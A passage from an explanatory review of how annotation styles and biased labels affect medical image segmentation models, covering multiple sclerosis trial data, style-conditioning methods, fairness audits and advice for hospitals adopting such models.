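| Earlier trial | Conditioned, before and after | Naive, before | Naive, after (existing parameters) | Naive, after (new parameters) |
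|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRMS-A | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.768 | 0.710 |
| RRMS-B | 0.789 | 0.789 | 0.759 | 0.699 |
| SPMS-A | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.758 | 0.699 |
| "PPMS-A" | 0.745 | 0.744 | 0.730 | 0.723 |

Old annotation styles can become useful again. Cardinell points out that researchers resumed two of the trials several years later with some of the same patients. If the new labels followed a different style, a patient's lesions could seem to grow or shrink even if the lesions had not changed.

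The naive model's losses are easy to prevent. Cardinell suggests keeping its original normalization parameters and adding a second set for the new trial. This turns it into a conditioned model with one style for the old pool and one for the new data.

### When the style is unknown

All these methods require each scan's dataset to be specified. A hospital that was not in the training data has no parameters of its own, so it must label a few scans or pick an existing style.

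Nichyporuk and colleagues tried to remove the need to name a style when it depends on something visible in the scan. They used 1,000 patients from RRMS-A, about 34 percent of whom had lesions that light up after an injection of the contrast agent gadolinium. For the patients with these lesions, they widened all the lesion labels. This imitates a rater who sees such a lesion, concludes that the treatment has failed and doesn't correct the software's other outlines. A second network computed the scales and shifts from the whole scan.

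The method raised Dice from an ordinary model's 0.659 to 0.762 in patients without enhancing lesions, and from 0.761 to 0.775 in patients with them. It can work only if the scan contains a cue to the annotation style, and scans from most of the real trials seem to lack one.

Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh (2024), in *Segmentation Style Discovery*, introduced StyleSeg, a method that learns annotation styles from images and masks without a record of who drew each mask. The user sets the number of styles, and one network produces that many masks for every image. During training, the method finds the mask closest to the reference label and moves it closer. A second network learns to predict which style a label belongs to, and its predictions help keep the other masks plausible. Over many images, one output might come to have tight, jagged borders and another loose ones.

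On 10,000 images of skin lesions, an ordinary model scored 0.800. The best of StyleSeg's masks scored 0.869 with two styles and 0.899 with ten, but picking the best mask requires the reference label, which a clinic would not have. In a harder test, Abhishek and colleagues fixed one style for each of 27 combinations of annotator, labelling tool and reviewer's experience. With two styles, 22 of the 27 combinations scored higher than with a single style, although they chose each fixed style using the same labels they scored it against.

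The styles matched individual annotators only loosely. In a version with three styles, each of the three labelling tools most often matched a different style. This result, from a field far from multiple sclerosis, fits the idea that software shapes annotation style.

StyleSeg cannot yet determine how many styles a dataset contains, and it may mistake errors for a style. Abhishek and colleagues found that many of one annotator's masks were wrong. *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* (2025), which introduced a larger public collection of this kind, reports that 23 of 2,394 images had masks that did not overlap at all. Abhishek and colleagues trained StyleSeg on images with at least two masks each, so it is unclear how well it would work on the trial scans, which have only one each.

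### Adapting to individual raters

Other recent methods learn each rater's style, mostly from images that several people have labelled. Karimijafarbigloo, Khosravi and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation*, used scans of 170 patients with cancer of the upper throat, which four oncologists had outlined independently. An ordinary model trained on the third oncologist's outlines scored 0.792 against that oncologist's labels for the test patients, while one trained on the first oncologist's outlines scored 0.732 against the same labels. The scans were identical, so the scanner and the patients cannot explain the difference.

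Their own method first trains a shared network to suppress scanner artefacts. It then freezes that network and trains a small module, with about 70,000 of the model's 30 million parameters, to reproduce how each rater treats edges and fine texture. This resembles, in principle, retraining only the CIN parameters. On the throat cancer scans, the method's Dice score averaged 0.816 across the four raters, compared with 0.804 for D-Persona, an earlier method.

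On a set of lung nodule scans, Karimijafarbigloo and colleagues report an average score of 0.908 for their method and 0.892 for the comparison. But the four individual scores they list for their method average 0.899, so the improvement there may be about 0.007 rather than 0.016.

*ProSona* (2025) replaces the fixed list of raters with a continuous range of styles, and the user chooses a style through written instructions. It improved average Dice by more than one percentage point over D-Persona on lung and prostate scans. A clinician could in principle describe the outline they want without knowing whose style it resembles. The model still has to learn its range of styles from images that several experts have labelled.

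*Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process* (2026) gives each annotator two quantities, a bias and a variability, and adds them to a prediction based on the image alone. Researchers can calculate directly how an annotator's habits change the result, which is difficult with scales and shifts spread over 14 layers. Applying this method to the multiple sclerosis trials would require records of who corrected each scan.

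## Fair evaluation, fairness to patients and clinical use

Nichyporuk and colleagues use "fair" mainly to describe how models are tested. In their sense, a fair evaluation does not penalize a model for outlining lesions by a different but valid rule. Fairness to patients is about whether labels or errors differ by sex, age, skin tone or another characteristic. A model can get a fair evaluation and still be unfair to patients, for example if it outlines lesions less accurately in women than in men when scored against labels in its own annotation style.

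### Fair tests of a model

Each trial has only one set of labels, so Nichyporuk and colleagues consider it "essentially impossible" to evaluate a single-trial model fairly on a trial labelled in a different style. They regard their conditioned model as adequate even where it scores badly when given the wrong trial name, because it does well when given the right one.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. In the ten-scan experiment, before any retraining, the conditioned model scored higher on SPMS-A in one of its two styles than in the other. Nichyporuk and colleagues explain that the higher-scoring style is simply closer to SPMS-A's labels, but someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the model segments better in that style. A competition with a single test set could likewise reward a team because its training labels happened to resemble the test labels.

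This argument is easy to overuse, since a difference in style could excuse almost any poor score on outside data. One check is to show readers where the model and the reference disagree, without telling them which mask came from the model. Style is a plausible explanation if the model's borders are a little wider everywhere, but not if it marks healthy tissue or misses lesions that every reader would include. Missed small lesions are harder to judge because the model may have learned from its labels to skip them, and someone then has to decide whether those labels suit the purpose.

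### Labels that depend on the patient

Both meanings of fairness are relevant to what Nichyporuk and colleagues call detection bias, a systematic difference in how people assess outcomes in identifiable groups. They cite a study of many clinical trials in which raters who knew the patients' treatment gave significantly different labels from raters who did not. But hiding information from raters can also cause problems. In other work they cite, some annotators without access to the medical history produced potentially "unacceptable" labels.

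In their gadolinium test, the team simulated a bias of this kind by widening the labels of patients with enhancing lesions. They call it "conceivable" that a hurried rater would produce this bias, but give no evidence that this happened in a real trial.

An enhancing lesion can be anywhere in the brain, so the cue may be far from the border the network is drawing. The image-conditioned model therefore uses an encoder to condense the whole scan into a set of numbers. At each normalization layer, a small linear layer turns those numbers into a scale and a shift for every channel.

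The gap in Dice between patients with and without enhancing lesions was 0.102 for the naively pooled model and 0.013 for the image-conditioned one. The image-conditioned model still did worse than models trained on each group separately, perhaps because it missed some enhancing lesions, which can be as small as three voxels.

The narrower gap does not mean that the conditioned model treats the two groups equally well. The team scored each group against its own labels, including the enlarged ones, so the model did well on patients with enhancing lesions by reproducing outlines that were too wide. In a clinic, it would overstate these patients' lesion volume. Correcting the bias would mean using the scales and shifts for patients without enhancing lesions on all patients.

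The pooled model's errors also show that biased labels in one group can harm another group. About two thirds of the patients had unaltered labels, but the model's outlines still leaned toward the enlarged style, and it scored worst on the patients with unaltered labels.

### How biased labels distort a fairness audit

Parikh and colleagues, who cite the 2022 paper, studied how biased labels affect measurements of fairness. They used 30,000 images of faces whose original masks they could treat as the truth, and shrank the masks of some or all of the women. They measured accuracy by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one, given here as a percentage.

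When they shrank half of the women's masks, an ordinary model's IoU was 11.4 points lower for women than for men against the biased labels and 5.5 points lower against the true ones. When they shrank three quarters of the women's masks, the gap against the true labels rose to 17.0 points but the gap against the biased labels fell to 10.0, which made the model look fairer although it had become less fair.

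This happens because a model learns a consistent bias more easily than an inconsistent one. When only half of the women's masks are shrunk, nothing in an image shows whether its mask was shrunk, so the model's predictions often differ from the labels. When all of them are shrunk, the model learns to predict smaller masks for women, and its predictions match the labels more closely. It then scored 96.6 for men and 93.9 for women against the biased labels, although the true gap was 21.0 points.

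Biased labels can also exaggerate a performance gap between groups. Breast cancer segmentation models do worse on younger patients, which researchers commonly attribute to breast density. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) found age-related bias in the automated labels of a breast cancer dataset and called the resulting distortion the "biased ruler" effect. Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) report in *False Confidence* that these labels made the age gap look larger than it was.

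Juni and colleagues found a third kind of distortion in MRI scans of the neck. About 40 percent of the scans in their dataset had labels that radiologists had reviewed, and a model trained on those had labelled the rest. To compare the two kinds of label on the same 76 test scans, they trained a similar model and used its output as a second reference. They then scored one unchanged set of predictions against both:

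| | Expert labels | Automated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average Dice | 0.897 | 0.973 |
| Gap in median Dice between best and worst age groups | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| Standard deviation within groups | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| Statistically significant differences | 0 of 63 tests | 11 of 63 tests |

The age gap shrank but became statistically significant. Both models had learned partly from the same expert labels and made similar errors, so the scores varied much less and even a tiny difference could reach significance. Juni and colleagues consider the age difference real but clinically negligible, and attribute it to spinal degeneration. They recommend reporting the size of a gap as well as its significance, and saying where the reference labels came from.

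The multiple sclerosis labels fall between these two kinds, because software drafted them and experts corrected them. If the experts left much of the draft unchanged, scores on trials labelled with the same software could be too high for a similar reason. The published results are not enough to tell whether those scores are too high.

### Giving everyone the same style

Parikh and colleagues also tested a correction that closely resembles the trial-conditioned model. During training, their network learns separate scales and shifts for each group of people. When they use it, they give every image the settings of one reference group, whose labels they believe to be cleaner. Arbel's group instead selects a style to match each dataset's labels.

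The correction reduced the true gap from 21.0 to 8.9 points when all of the women's masks were shrunk, and from 5.5 to 0.5 when half of them were. But in the second case, the gap measured against the biased labels rose slightly, from 11.5 to 12.0, because the corrected outlines no longer matched the shrunken masks. A hospital with only the biased labels would have concluded that the correction had failed.

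The choice of reference group matters a great deal. In another run with half of the masks shrunk, the same trained network had an average true IoU of 96.8 and a gap of 0.6 points when set to the men's style, but 88.5 and 5.0 points when set to the women's style. Parikh and colleagues also tried selecting the reference group automatically, by picking the group that the model fitted more easily early in training. But a group can also be easier to fit because its images are simpler, so they recommend expert checks.

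The method works poorly when group membership is a poor predictor of annotation style. In one test, 85 percent of the women's masks and 65 percent of the men's came from simulated annotators who drew them too small. The correction reduced the true gap only from 8.9 to 7.0 points, because many of the reference group's masks were also too small. On cell images, where the two annotation styles differed only slightly, the method did no better than some standard fairness methods.

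When the team trained on a smaller set of 8,000 face images, simpler remedies worked better than style conditioning. Style conditioning reduced the true gap from 10.7 to 6.4 points, training on the men's images alone reduced it to 1.3, and further training on a small set of correctly labelled images reduced it to 0.5. That small set contained 200 images according to the results table, but 1,000 according to the accompanying text. Discarding a group's labels is riskier in medicine, where the anatomy or disease may also differ between groups, but checking a few hundred labels may be more worthwhile than designing a new network.

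When clean labels are unavailable, Parikh and colleagues propose an audit that finds cases where a model confidently disagrees with the labels. In a set of skin-lesion images, before the team had altered any labels, the audit flagged about twice as much disagreement on darker skin as on lighter skin (27.2 versus 13.9 percent). The difference could reflect biased labels or harder images. The audit works less well when a group's labels are all biased in the same way, because the model learns the bias and stops disagreeing with the labels.

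### Valid style or error?

Nichyporuk and colleagues mostly describe annotation styles as worth preserving, whereas Parikh and colleagues treat one group's style as an error to correct. This is partly because their examples differ. A mask that cuts off the edge of a face is wrong because the face has a visible outline, but a multiple sclerosis lesion has no sharp edge to check a mask against.

The best argument for preserving annotation styles is that labels serve a purpose, as in the example of the two imaginary hospitals. Requiring a single style would make the labels worse for at least one hospital. It would also hide a choice that has no neutral option, such as how much diffusely abnormal white matter to include.

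Some differences in annotation, however, serve no purpose. If raters draw tumours too large in one group of patients, a model trained on their labels may do the same, and Parikh and colleagues warn that such errors can carry over into surgery or radiotherapy plans. Calling this error a style would wrongly suggest that the raters chose it. Tissue samples or later scans could also sometimes show that one annotation rule is better than another.

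These positions are compatible if the people using the labels can give a reason for each difference. In a volume study, it may be reasonable to draw wider outlines for every patient, but drawing them only for older patients needs a medical justification, and a rater's lack of time doesn't provide one. Even a uniform rule can affect patients unequally. For example, leaving out small lesions hardly changes the count for someone with a few large ones, but could exclude most of the lesions of someone at an early stage.

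Conditioning does not distinguish careless labelling rules from deliberate ones, because the network learns both in the same way. In the multiple sclerosis data, each trial enrolled patients with one form of the disease. If one trial's labels had been poor, a model that always used the matching trial's style would have produced poor outlines for patients with that form and still scored well against those labels. The user can avoid this by choosing one suitable style for all patients, which is in effect what Parikh and colleagues do.

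### Arbel's other work on fairness

Arbel has also studied whether models' uncertainty estimates are equally reliable across patient groups. In *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023) tested models on skin lesions, brain tumours and clinical scores in Alzheimer's disease. They removed each model's least certain predictions and checked whether the accuracy gap between groups shrank, as it should if the wrong predictions are the uncertain ones.

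For skin lesions, an ordinary model passed this test when the team compared patients under 60 with older ones. Training on equal numbers from each group reduced the initial gap but lowered accuracy in both groups, and the gap grew as the team removed uncertain predictions. The balanced model therefore made confident mistakes more often in one group.

Mehta and colleagues compared results for large and small brain tumours. Models score much worse on the small ones, but some of that difference may come from the Dice score, which penalises errors more heavily in small structures. The balanced model was also trained on only 60 scans, compared with 198 for the ordinary one, so balancing may not be the only reason for its poor results.

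The group has more recently examined the same concern in general-purpose AI models. Shen, Szeto and colleagues, in *Exposing and Mitigating Calibration Biases and Demographic Unfairness*, gave GPT-4o-mini four example patients and asked it to classify medical images. On skin lesions, the model's calibration error, the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy, differed by 30.3 percentage points between younger and older patients. Their correction, CALIN, reduced the difference to 3.1 points without changing the overall accuracy of 74.8 percent.

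CALIN prompts the model with the same question but no image, once in general and once for each group, for example whether an arbitrary male patient's eye scan shows glaucoma. It treats any departure from even odds as bias and adjusts the model's later answers accordingly. The method is practical because it needs no extra labelled data, but even odds may be the wrong starting point when a disease is more common in one group.

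In the academic profile *Amar Kumar*, Kumar describes several projects under Arbel's supervision on classifiers that rely on medical devices visible in chest X-rays instead of signs of disease. PRISM (2025) can remove the device from an image and leave the rest largely unchanged, or remove the disease and leave the device. Researchers can use these images to train classifiers that rely less on the device. Nichyporuk also worked on two of the earlier projects, from 2023 and 2024.

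The studies of uncertainty and calibration treat the reference labels as correct, so any bias in those labels would also bias their fairness measures. Uncertainty estimates are also unlikely to reveal a consistent labelling bias, because a model trained on uniformly narrow outlines can learn to predict narrow outlines with low uncertainty.

Arbel has publicly presented AI as a support for doctors. In an interview with NeurologyLive, *Tal Arbel, PhD* (2019), she said that many machine learning techniques were "not regularly used in the clinic". At a public lecture on cancer research, she argued that showing a model's uncertainty returns the decision to the clinician, according to The McGill Daily's *AI and Cancer Research*. Her McGill University profile, *Professor Tal Arbel*, lists fair, robust and well-calibrated predictions among her research goals.

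More recently, Arbel has discussed choosing treatments. In *The new frontier of AI and neurology*, Davidson (2026) reports that Arbel's team used data from six multiple sclerosis trials to predict disability up to two years ahead, and that Arbel hopes such models can match patients to their best treatment. Davidson also presents PRISM as a check against bias in medical images, but does not discuss annotation style. Annotation style would matter if a treatment model used lesion counts or volumes from trials with different labelling rules, because differences in labelling could then look like real differences between patients.

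### Using a model in a hospital

A hospital considering a segmentation model should first find out how people made its training labels. Useful details include the software and its version, the instructions to raters, what the raters knew about the patients, and how thoroughly they corrected the software's output. Nichyporuk and colleagues cite an earlier recommendation that dataset creators share their labelling rules with users. Juni and colleagues add that datasets should show which labels came from experts and which from a machine.

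If the model can produce several annotation styles, the choice should depend on the clinical purpose. Nichyporuk and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one trial's style is better for detecting lesions and another's is better for estimating their volume. A hospital that wants to measure volume should use the second style, even if its patients resemble those in the first trial. It should also use the same style for all of a patient's scans, so that a difference in how lesions are outlined isn't mistaken for a change in the disease.

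The hospital should then label some of its own scans, using the rule it wants the model to follow. Five labelled scans were enough to recover part of the lost accuracy in Cardinell's test, but the hospital needs more labelled scans to check the result, including some from each patient group it is concerned about. Besides Dice scores, this check should include lesion counts, total volumes and the direction of the errors, which can show whether the model consistently marks too much or too little tissue as lesion in one group.

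Local labels also affect the cutoff that turns a model's probabilities into decisions. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained models to classify breast density from mammograms after adding errors to the labels of one manufacturer's images. When that manufacturer supplied most of the images, the models found 89.8 percent of its positive cases with a cutoff chosen on clean labels, but 51.8 percent with one chosen on biased labels.

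Better pretrained models may reduce the number of local labels a hospital needs. Arbel's publication list at Mila includes the results of FOMO25, a challenge that tested 19 brain MRI models on scans from routine care with few labelled examples. The strongest models, trained on outside data, beat conventional models trained on data from the test setting. Such a model would still learn what to count as a lesion from the few local examples, so the quality of those examples matters even more.

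If a model scores poorly on outside data, the hospital should inspect the scans and labels before rejecting it. The hospital should also inspect them when the model scores well, because the labels in two datasets made with the same software can omit the same faint lesions, and a model that misses those lesions will still agree with the reference. To find them, the hospital needs readers to outline lesions on some scans without seeing the software's draft.
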